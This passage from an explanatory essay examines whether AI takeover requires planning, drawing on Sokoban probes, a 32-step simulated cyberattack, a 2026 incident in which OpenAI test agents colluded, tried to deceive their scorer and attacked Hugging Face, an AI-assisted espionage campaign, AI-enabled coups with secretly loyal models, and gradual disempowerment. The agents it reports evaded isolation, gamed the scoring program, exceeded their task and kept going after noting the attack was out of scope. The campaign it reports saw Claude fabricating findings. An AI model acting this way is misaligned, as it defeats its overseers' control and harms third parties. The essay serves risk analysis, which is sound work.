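The altered plan nearly always decided where the agent walked. The evidence for boxes is weaker, because 19% to 44% of those attempts failed. Results for the random patterns also varied widely between patterns. But the plans and the ability to use extra time emerged together. The researchers saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read well also solved more levels when they had time to think.

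An agent can learn to look ahead inside its network even if nobody builds in a planner, so a developer who wants a capable system without planning can't get one just by leaving the planner out. The result also fits the reasoning behind the necessity argument, because mistakes in Sokoban can be irreversible and the agent faces levels it hasn't seen. But it doesn't show that an agent without plans would have failed.

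Plans are also easy to find in Sokoban. The rules never change, the agent sees the whole board, and this network's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look. They also found signs of planning in another game, Mini PacMan, and in a different type of network playing Sokoban. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Evidence about language models covers much shorter distances, as in the rhyming studies described earlier. Researchers in those studies also had to know in advance what to look for, such as a rhyme, just as the Sokoban probes relied on squares and directions. This is harder to know for an agent that spends hours on a task and can reach its goal in many ways, so most of the evidence about such agents is what they achieve and write.

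### A 32-step attack without defenders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failures averaged about 18.

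A newer version did better, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*, a report on the small news site TokenFeed. It also reports that the model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it.

These results require high reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to complete the chain in 3 attempts out of 10, and about 98% of the time to complete it in 6. A step counts as a success here even if the agent needed several tries, and failed tries carried little penalty. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that setting off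 an alert had no consequences.

Resistance would considerably reduce the agent's chance of success. If, for illustration, a security team had a 3% chance at each step of noticing the agent and shutting it out, the agent would get through 32 steps unnoticed only 38% of the time. Its success rate would fall from 30% to 11%, or from 60% to 23%. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute's conclusion that the model can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. The magazine adds that the model might do better with more computing power per attempt.

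The simulation therefore tests the agent on a long chain of steps but leaves out two of the necessity argument's four premises, that people resist and that a failed attempt may be the last. Because most steps gave an informative result and the agent could retry without penalty, an act-observe loop could explain much of the success. The agent may also have looked ahead, but we can't tell from the number of completed steps whether it did, or how new the steps were. Intrusions from reconnaissance to takeover are well documented, so Claude Mythos Preview had probably seen many of the individual acts in training, though their particular order may have been new.

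RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should now include active defenders, because models may soon complete every simulation that has none. RAND also saw one model build on another model's progress in the same target, which saved time and money. Agents can therefore complete a longer chain of steps together than any one of them carries out, as happened on a much larger scale in July 2026.

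### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into parts of the systems that run its service. No person directed the attack, which distinguishes it from espionage campaigns in which people give AI agents their goal.

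The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included what the agents wrote to themselves before acting. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

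ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Because of this, agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to fool the program that scored them, and they used the message board to do it together. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI's shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that these actions were misaligned with the goals of the tasks. Both descriptions can be true, since an agent can pursue a passing score by means that defeat the purpose of the test.

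METR had AI systems classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
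| Resetting the software that they had to exploit | 25 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These classifications, which METR did not have time to check in detail, suggest that nearly all the agents had narrow, temporary goals. None of the categories describes a goal of controlling people. But 66 agents also aimed to get infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any purpose. This gives some support to the claim that plans for ordinary goals often involve acquiring resources.

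The agents often wrote about getting past automated checks, but METR's scans found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans. Across all the transcripts, the scans found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

### Forecasts written before acting

Some of the agents' written reasoning was look-ahead in the full sense, because it compared actions by their expected consequences. One agent had prepared an experiment that would collect information about the scoring program when the agent submitted its work. It wrote that the experiment would help in at most 5% of cases and had perhaps a more than 20% chance of harming its own result. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting. Another agent, which still had a large budget for its task, considered giving up its own attempt at the task so it could run a test for the group. It wrote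 that its chance of success might already be near zero, so giving up the attempt was rational, and it agreed to run the test. METR could not establish how that test ended.

Many other agents joined the attack without any such calculation. They often "lacked a clear story", in METR's words, of how it would help them, and acted on a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. An agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators did make a kind of forecast, but only one step ahead. It wrote that records of earlier attempts might contain new ideas even if all those attempts had failed.

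The forecasts were also often wrong. The agents' computing environments restarted from time to time, and one agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come from very little data. The wave didn't come at that time, and other agents soon pointed out the mistake. A later forecast of the same kind persuaded some agents to speed up their plans, but the wave arrived much later than predicted.

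The agents' most harmful mistake was believing that the scoring program would read their records and reject any answer obtained by an unintended route. They had worked out the answers to their tasks by such a route within hours of setting up the message board. METR understands that OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. Agents that simply submitted whatever answers they had would have cheated on the test but harmed no one else, so these agents did far more damage by acting on a false prediction.

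It is uncertain how much the written reasoning caused the actions. An agent might settle on an action inside its network and then write a justification for it. The Sokoban experiments suggest checking this by changing a written forecast, leaving everything else the same and seeing whether the agent acts differently. METR could not try this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so the investigators could only read what it had written.

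One exchange came close to such a test by accident. An agent realised that it could email the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and it asked the other agents whether it should. One of them vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. A short message from another agent apparently changed what it did, but the evidence is weak, because the first agent already had doubts and might have dropped the idea anyway.

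Moral reservations had much less effect. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most continued. METR found one that refused to take part for this reason. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded that it should continue. A monitor would have found many signs that agents knew they were doing wrong, but those signs were poor predictors of what the agents would do next.

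### Whether any agent planned the whole attack

The attack developed through a series of small steps by different agents:

- On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.
- On July 9, the same agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful and asked whether anyone had access.
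- On July 10, a second agent took up the request and obtained working logins.
- Early on July 11, the second agent found a way to extract private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.
- That afternoon, a third agent gained control of a Hugging Face server and began to assign parts of the attack to others.
- Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons that METR could not determine. All eleven of the agents it had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by then.
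- On July 13, Hugging Face locked out those that remained.

In METR's account, nobody planned this sequence in advance. Each step was a sensible response to the one before it, so the attack as a whole resembled an act-observe loop in which hundreds of agents took the steps and used the message board as shared memory. Many of the agents looked a step or two ahead, and together they produced a sequence much longer than the plans most of them wrote down.

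On July 9, the agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer, which had the most ambitious plan of any agent, set itself two objectives, to make the group's answers look legitimate and to remove the evidence that it had already seen its own answer. It divided the work into three lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

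This agent was clearly a planner, but it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. It sent some assignments once the attack was under way, in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software under test. Other agents found no connection, and the planner seemed to lose interest. The transfer of notes matters because it let the project outlive the agent that began it, as a goal does in a page of instructions in one reader's reply to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*.

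Working as a group also let the agents learn from a member's failure. One agent volunteered for a test that others suspected might end its run, and it did. Within about ten minutes, other agents had warned everyone not to repeat the test. The necessity argument depends on the premise that an AI system can't learn from fatal mistakes, but many copies that share their results can, as long as people don't respond to the failures.

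People noticed some of the activity, but their responses did not end it. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. After an outage on July 4, staff found that agents had compromised the shared service the agents were using to communicate, and took it offline. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages for each other. OpenAI did not connect the activity to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20.

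The agents may have partly practised for the new message board during training, although it looks like an improvised answer to a countermeasure and the most inventive step in the incident. OpenAI reports that on May 12 an agent in a training run left a note asking whether anyone could supply a missing file, and that others found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. The research agents that created the July board had gone through training during this period. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases. Whether training ever rewarded the notes is unknown, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

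The agents developed rules for claiming tasks and vetoing risky actions, and adopted digital signatures after one accidentally impersonated another. Some rules worked badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. METR believes the group reached some results that no agent could have reached alone, but it couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped. During the period METR studied, the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for.

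METR warns that its findings may also exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

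The incident offers little evidence about how such a group would cope with determined resistance. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, none of the few whose reactions METR quotes formed a new plan. Two decided to wait, and another told the group that its login no longer worked. Most of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped by then. A takeover attempt would have to continue well beyond this point, while people who knew about it tried to end it.

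### The quality of the experimental evidence

Uuk and colleagues graded earlier and more controlled evidence. Three of them scored each study of their eight properties on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. No study earned the top mark on the third question, which is a main reason their overall verdict was only "weakly plausible".

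Of the eight properties, Uuk and colleagues found the most support for strategic deception, with seven assessments that included several independent demonstrations. But they could not tell whether the models were deceiving people in pursuit of a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies reached opposite conclusions. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of their own circumstances. They rated the other five properties weakly plausible, including agency, which they describe in terms of autonomy, generality and the complexity of goals. None of the eight properties is look-ahead, so an agent that relied on flexible habits could in principle score highly on agency.

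Because the review stops at mid-2025, it includes neither the 32-step test nor the Hugging Face incident. The incident partly addresses the criticism about artificial settings, because the agents left a test and entered a real company's systems. It is a weaker example of the power-seeking that Uuk and colleagues examined, since most of these agents were trying to find out how a program would score them. The review cites a scale on which "strict" loss of control must be both severe and hard to interrupt. The incident doesn't meet that standard, because Hugging Face cut off the agents within days. Neither the simulated attack nor the real one provides evidence about passive loss of control, which the review left out, or about cases in which people deliberately hand decisions to AI.

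## Takeover planned by people and carried out with AI

No person led the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but people could also plan a takeover themselves and use AI for skill, labour or obedience. They would choose the aim and the order of the steps, and AI systems would do work that once needed many willing helpers. Like the cook with a recipe, these systems could follow the plan without looking ahead. The conclusion that the AI itself must look ahead would not apply here, because that conclusion depends on no person supplying the plan.

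If people use AI to seize power, the result is not strictly an AI takeover, because people end up in control. But nearly everyone else could lose their influence over the future without any AI system having planned it.

### Why coups need willing people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research institute Forethought. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about the report on the AXRP podcast, Davidson first described how coups work without AI.

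In a military coup, officers use troops to seize important buildings and declare a new government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their power one at a time, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which many observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but executive coups less reliably.

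Both kinds depend on other people's cooperation. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers don't want to fight each other and so tend to join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won. They might capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, and if nobody objects, the claim starts to look true. Support from a tenth of the army can be enough, because the other soldiers may dislike the plotters but can't safely find out how many others agree.

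Cooperation also matters after a coup. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because much of society was dissatisfied and the country couldn't function well without the help of those who were.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a plot needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 8%. If machines that never refuse replace 40 of the people, that chance rises to about 60%. Real refusals aren't independent. In Singh's theory, people watch one another, so one public refusal may encourage many more. Replacing people with machines would also remove that effect.

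### How AI could replace cooperation

The Forethought report describes several ways AI could weaken this check, and they differ in how much the AI has to look ahead.

One risk is that AI systems could obey a single person. A head of state who wants to break the law today has to find officials and soldiers willing to help, and usually needs a cause they can support. Davidson told AXRP that sufficiently powerful AI systems could replace these people and follow instructions "with far fewer qualms". His most extreme example is a robot that can fully replace a soldier. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, but Davidson thinks current law might allow the armed forces to program robots to follow the president's orders. Plotters might succeed with only 10% of the machines following them if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

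An obedient robot doesn't need to know that a coup is happening. It may have to look ahead a little to cross a street or avoid an ambush, but it doesn't need to predict how judges or voters will react, because the people giving the orders do that.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve the public. Davidson and his co-authors imagine the head of an AI company ordering the company's AI systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on until secretly loyal AI controlled military equipment. Whether these systems would have to predict the consequences of their actions depends on how the loyalty works. Researchers have already trained language models to behave normally until a chosen cue appears, and a model can learn such a response without predicting its consequences. But a system that has to judge for itself when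 and how to help the person it is loyal to must predict what its actions will lead to.

A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it for political strategy, propaganda, weapons design and hacking. Davidson describes an executive coup as a long struggle in which a leader and their opponents keep trying to outmanoeuvre each other, so exclusive access to very good advice could be decisive. The AI does predict consequences here, because it works out which strategy is likely to succeed, but a person chooses the aim. In the report's fictional example, the head of a government AI project fears losing control of his technology, and his AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

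The report focuses on AI that outperforms top human experts at strategic planning and other skills useful for seizing power. Its scenarios therefore usually include an AI that plans well, though plotters might not need one if enough machines obeyed them.

### Could other people still stop a coup?

Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so *AI-Enabled Coups* argues from history and from assumptions about future AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not enough to show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment would follow. Anyone predicting either also has to explain how that power would become harmful and why the available means of correcting it would fail.

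Davidson and his co-authors partly explain this by arguing that AI could replace people who strike or refuse to cooperate. A new ruler could eventually replace even loyal supporters and would then depend on almost nobody. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise warns that automating key state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize or consolidate power, though only "in the longer run". Until machines can do most of the physical and administrative work, a ruler who loses the public's cooperation could face the same difficulty as the government in Ghana.

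The argument also depends on opponents not having similar AI. If courts, journalists, legislatures and rival politicians had equally good advice, the plotters would lose much of their advantage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that wider access makes it harder to know whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities.

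Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Copies of one model would probably respond to an order in much the same way, whereas human soldiers and officials vary. This could make refusal a stronger check on a takeover, because plotters could not find a more willing copy, but also a more fragile one, because anyone who changed the model's loyalties would change them in every copy.

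People who plan a takeover with AI also have to trust it. If they replace human helpers with AI, they lose the people who might have noticed that the AI had aims of its own. Such an AI might leave a human ruler in office for as long as that was useful and take control later. In that case the human coup would have been the first stage of an AI takeover that the AI had planned.

### The division of work in an espionage campaign

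People and AI divided the work of a large spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and succeeded in a handful of intrusions.

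People chose the targets and decided when to move from examining a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen logins to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and making the most consequential decision, which was to approve the break-in.

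The percentages are rough. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated them, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. It infers from the campaign's pace that Claude was working independently. The pace reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each one.

The order of the steps came partly from people and partly from the AI. The group had built software that kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Within a phase, Claude divided the work into smaller tasks, gave them to other copies of itself and used the results to choose further actions. Claude could have done much of this in an act-observe loop. Anthropic's account does not establish how far ahead Claude looked.

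The operators also hid their purpose from Claude. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into requests that each seemed harmless on their own. If Claude planned anything, it may have been planning a security test. A researcher who searched the model for an intention to spy might have found none, because it was the operators who intended to spy.

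Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company banned the group's accounts as it found them during an investigation of about ten days.

Checking could become a serious constraint in a larger operation. Suppose 1,000 AI systems each refer one problem a day to their operators, and each problem takes ten minutes. Handling them would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour days. With 50,000 systems, it would take more than 1,000 people. The plotters would then need many willing helpers again, unless they let the AI solve more of the problems itself.

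### Help for novices in a biology laboratory

The espionage group was already skilled. AI might be more dangerous if it could supply skill to people who had none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could, in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

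The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Participants could ask a model for the steps but had to carry them out by hand, which is almost the reverse of how work was divided in the espionage campaign.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show much about the models' effect. More people with language models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with language models also succeeded at this about six days sooner.

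Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. They had planned the trial expecting 40.4% of the model group and 18.8% of the other group to complete the core sequence. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

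The models seem to have helped people start and make progress more than they helped them finish. The group with models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. But the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which makes the original result a poor guide to current models, although a beginner may still be unable to follow accurate advice in a laboratory.

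AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience typically completed one longer task each. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. The contrast suggests that, at least with the models of the time, AI was better at supplying knowledge than at making up for a lack of practical skill.

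A plan and good advice may therefore not be enough for a coup if the physical work still needs trained people. The trial is weaker evidence about expert plotters, who could recognise bad advice, and about robots that do the work themselves. Hong and colleagues also caution that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

### Which form of the necessity argument survives

If people can make the plan and obedient machines can carry it out, a small group could seize power without an AI that predicts that outcome. The takeover would still require prediction, because the plotters themselves have to predict how others will respond. In Singh's account, for example, they announce their victory early because they expect the announcement to change what the soldiers believe.

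If "takeover" means that AI systems themselves end up in control, a coup that leaves a person in charge is not a counterexample to the claim that the AI must look ahead. But that definition makes the claim less useful for judging the danger, because people could still seize power using a model that doesn't plan ahead. Preventing that would depend on who can command the systems, whether anyone has given them a hidden loyalty, and which orders they refuse.

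A takeover may be hardest to carry out when AI does the least planning. When people resist, someone has to keep revising the plan, and a small group may not be able to do this quickly enough for a whole country. The group would then have a strong reason to give the AI a goal and let it work out the steps.

### When people give only a vague aim

Suppose a minister tells an AI system only to make sure that nobody can remove him from office. In the earlier example of a chain with 12 steps and 20 options at each, a person who specifies nine of the steps leaves the AI 8,000 possible sequences, one who specifies six leaves it 64 million, and one who specifies none leaves it about 4 × 10^15. The vaguer the instruction, the more the necessity argument applies to the AI as well as to the person.

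The AI would not need any lasting goal of its own, but it might choose steps that the minister had not considered and would have rejected. If those steps were irreversible, the outcome would depend on the AI's predictions of their consequences, even though the aim was the minister's.

The cases so far divide the work in different ways.

| Case | Who sets the aim | Who works out the steps | Who carries them out |
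|---|---|---|---|
| Coup with obedient machines (hypothetical) | People | People | Mostly AI |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | People | People choose targets and approve major moves, and Claude fills in the rest | Mostly Claude |
| Biology trial | The researchers | Novices, some with advice from models | Novices |
| The minister's vague request (hypothetical) | A person | AI | AI and people |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI sets the test, but the agents choose the attack | The agents | The agents |

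GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early examples of the reverse arrangement, in which AI drives the design of experiments and people do the physical laboratory work. These people may understand each task without knowing why the AI chose it, much as Claude carried out tasks in the espionage campaign without knowing their real purpose.

One way to tell who is planning is to see who changes the plan when something unexpected happens. When a court blocks one of the minister's steps, he is still the planner if the AI waits for new instructions, but if the AI finds a way around the ruling, it is doing at least that part of the planning. In the espionage campaign, Claude and people shared the planning, with Claude adapting to what it found inside a network and people deciding whether to go further.

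A person can also approve every step while doing very little of the planning. An operator who spends two minutes reviewing a recommendation that took an AI four hours to prepare may know almost nothing about the alternatives except what the AI has reported. If people routinely accept such recommendations, the AI effectively decides what happens.

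## Loss of control through accumulated delegation

An operator who approves AI recommendations he cannot judge has in effect handed the decisions to the AI. If most companies, government offices and households did the same, people could lose their influence over the future without any human or AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen, and several researchers had described versions of it earlier. If any of these accounts is right, disempowerment might not require an AI that predicts it.

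### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to do their work. A government that wants taxes and a capable army has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content, even if nobody votes. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people underrate it because it has always been there.

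In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies can profit by supplying those things. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less in wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Earlier machines also replaced workers, but each took over a narrow task and the workers could move to others. AI might be able to do those other tasks too. Kulveit and colleagues list several pressures on companies to use AI in place of people. A company that keeps people closely involved in every decision may be slower than its rivals. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Employers must also follow wage and safety rules for human workers that hardly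 apply to AI. And if people expect AI to take over a job, fewer will train for it, which makes it more likely that AI will replace them.

People could become richer during this process and still lose influence. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 20% a year while ordinary households' income grows by 5%. After ten years these households would earn 63% more, but their share of the economy would be about a quarter of what it had been. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

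Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them. A custom that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas would remove that limit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an August 2025 essay that criticises other parts of the argument, accepts this point. A small example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, but the character spread without anyone planning it, partly because machines reproduce it easily.

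Governments that live on oil revenue don't depend much on taxing their citizens, so they can ignore them while buying the loyalty of elites and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. If AI also staffed its police and offices, the government would have less to fear from officials who refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to correct another would shift the burden instead of removing it. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, it would gain power over its citizens just as it stopped needing their taxes. Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have an independent 50% chance of ceasing to respond to people. If any one that still responds can rescue the others, all three will fail 12.5% of the time. If one failure always brings on the others, all three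 will fail 87.5% of the time. The argument therefore depends heavily on how closely the failures are linked. Kulveit and colleagues support the link with examples, such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence both governments and public opinion, but they do not measure it.

### One sector, from first use to no easy way back

A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios, and this invented one shows how the pressures might combine. Ten companies distribute most of a country's food and earn a profit of 3% of sales. Each employs planners who decide what food to order and where to send it.

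At first, an AI system suggests orders and the planners accept or change them. A planner handles 40 orders a day and can spend 12 minutes on each. The system cuts costs by 2% of sales, and the companies that rely on it most lower their prices by that much. A company that refuses to rely on it must still match those prices, so its profit falls to about 1% of sales. Soon all ten companies rely on the system, and each planner approves 2,000 orders a day, or one every 14 seconds.

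The companies then stop hiring trainees. If 8% of the planners leave each year, only 43% remain after ten years, and they have spent the decade approving orders instead of planning them. Farms, hauliers and banks have automated their own operations too, and orders change every few minutes. Because the forecasts are good, warehouses now hold only two days' stock.

Then the system begins to neglect remote towns because deliveries there lower its measured performance. A minister proposes returning to human planning but learns that training enough planners would take three years.

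| Stage | What those involved try to predict | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests orders | Planners: will this order sell? | Switching off the software that day |
| Planners approve in bulk | Directors: will we lose customers if we refuse? | Accepting lower profits, or an agreement among all ten companies |
| No new trainees | Personnel managers: how many planners will we need? | Several years of recruitment and training |
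| Suppliers and banks automate too | AI systems: what will each shop need tomorrow? | Every company changing at once, with food shortages in the meantime |

Every prediction in the middle column could be accurate without anyone having predicted what is in the right-hand column. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same pattern in general terms. Once AI-run operations set the pace, companies need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take back control. The paper attributes this to a series of small, apparently sensible decisions.

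In this example, intervention would have been cheap in the early stages, when the government could have required companies to keep larger stocks and a reserve of working planners. But nothing had yet gone wrong, so few people would have seen a reason to pay for it.

### Measurable goals, selection and competition

Earlier versions of the idea differ on what steers the process. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano emphasized measurement. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't find out that way whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants. Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals that they can measure quickly, so those goals gain influence relative to other goals.

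Christiano expects this to go well for a while. Police forces, for example, bring down reported crime, but eventually they do it by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. People correct such problems by choosing better measures, until society becomes so complex that this job also goes to systems trained by trial and error. Society then moves towards whatever improves the measures, without anyone choosing that direction, because millions of systems are optimising for them at once. Christiano notes that one can win a person's vote either by trying different messages or by building a model that predicts their behaviour, so the process can happen whether or not the systems predict the consequences of their actions.

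Christiano's essay also describes a more abrupt danger from what he calls influence-seeking patterns, such as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Patterns that expand their own influence tend to become more common unless something suppresses them, and machine learning creates and tests enormous numbers of patterns.

This kind of selection doesn't need a planner. Suppose that 1% of the AI advisers in use happen to give advice that makes clients rely on them more. Their use grows by 50% a year, while use of all other advisers grows by 10%. After t years, the ratio of the first group to the second is

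(1/99) × (1.5/1.1)^t

After 15 years, most of the advisers encourage dependence, although none of them needs to predict that its advice will have this effect. Clients could stop this if they noticed it and switched advisers. Christiano worries that people would select for systems that seem straightforward, which would also favour systems that seem straightforward but aren't.

Christiano, however, gives his influence-seekers more foresight than this example requires. They perform well in training because doing so is a good way to gain influence, which sounds like a strategy. Later, during a war or a natural disaster, they stop cooperating because people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. To choose that moment deliberately, a system would have to predict whether people could recover. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an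 order and find that it has no effect.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, attributed the direction to competition. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story of a "production web". Software that recommends profitable decisions spreads through almost every industry, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and eventually need nothing from outside. They sell people cheap goods for years, so regulators can't show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, their facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

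Critch tells the story several times with different details. Companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another, and banks either lose their role or automate themselves. The result is always the same, so he calls the process agent-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't depend on who carries out which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may take the lead, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going in a similar way, by removing whoever produces more slowly.

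He applies the same idea to war. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks and promise all-out retaliation, and one system malfunctions. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers retaliate because of false information from the system. The outcome is the same even when people make the final decision.

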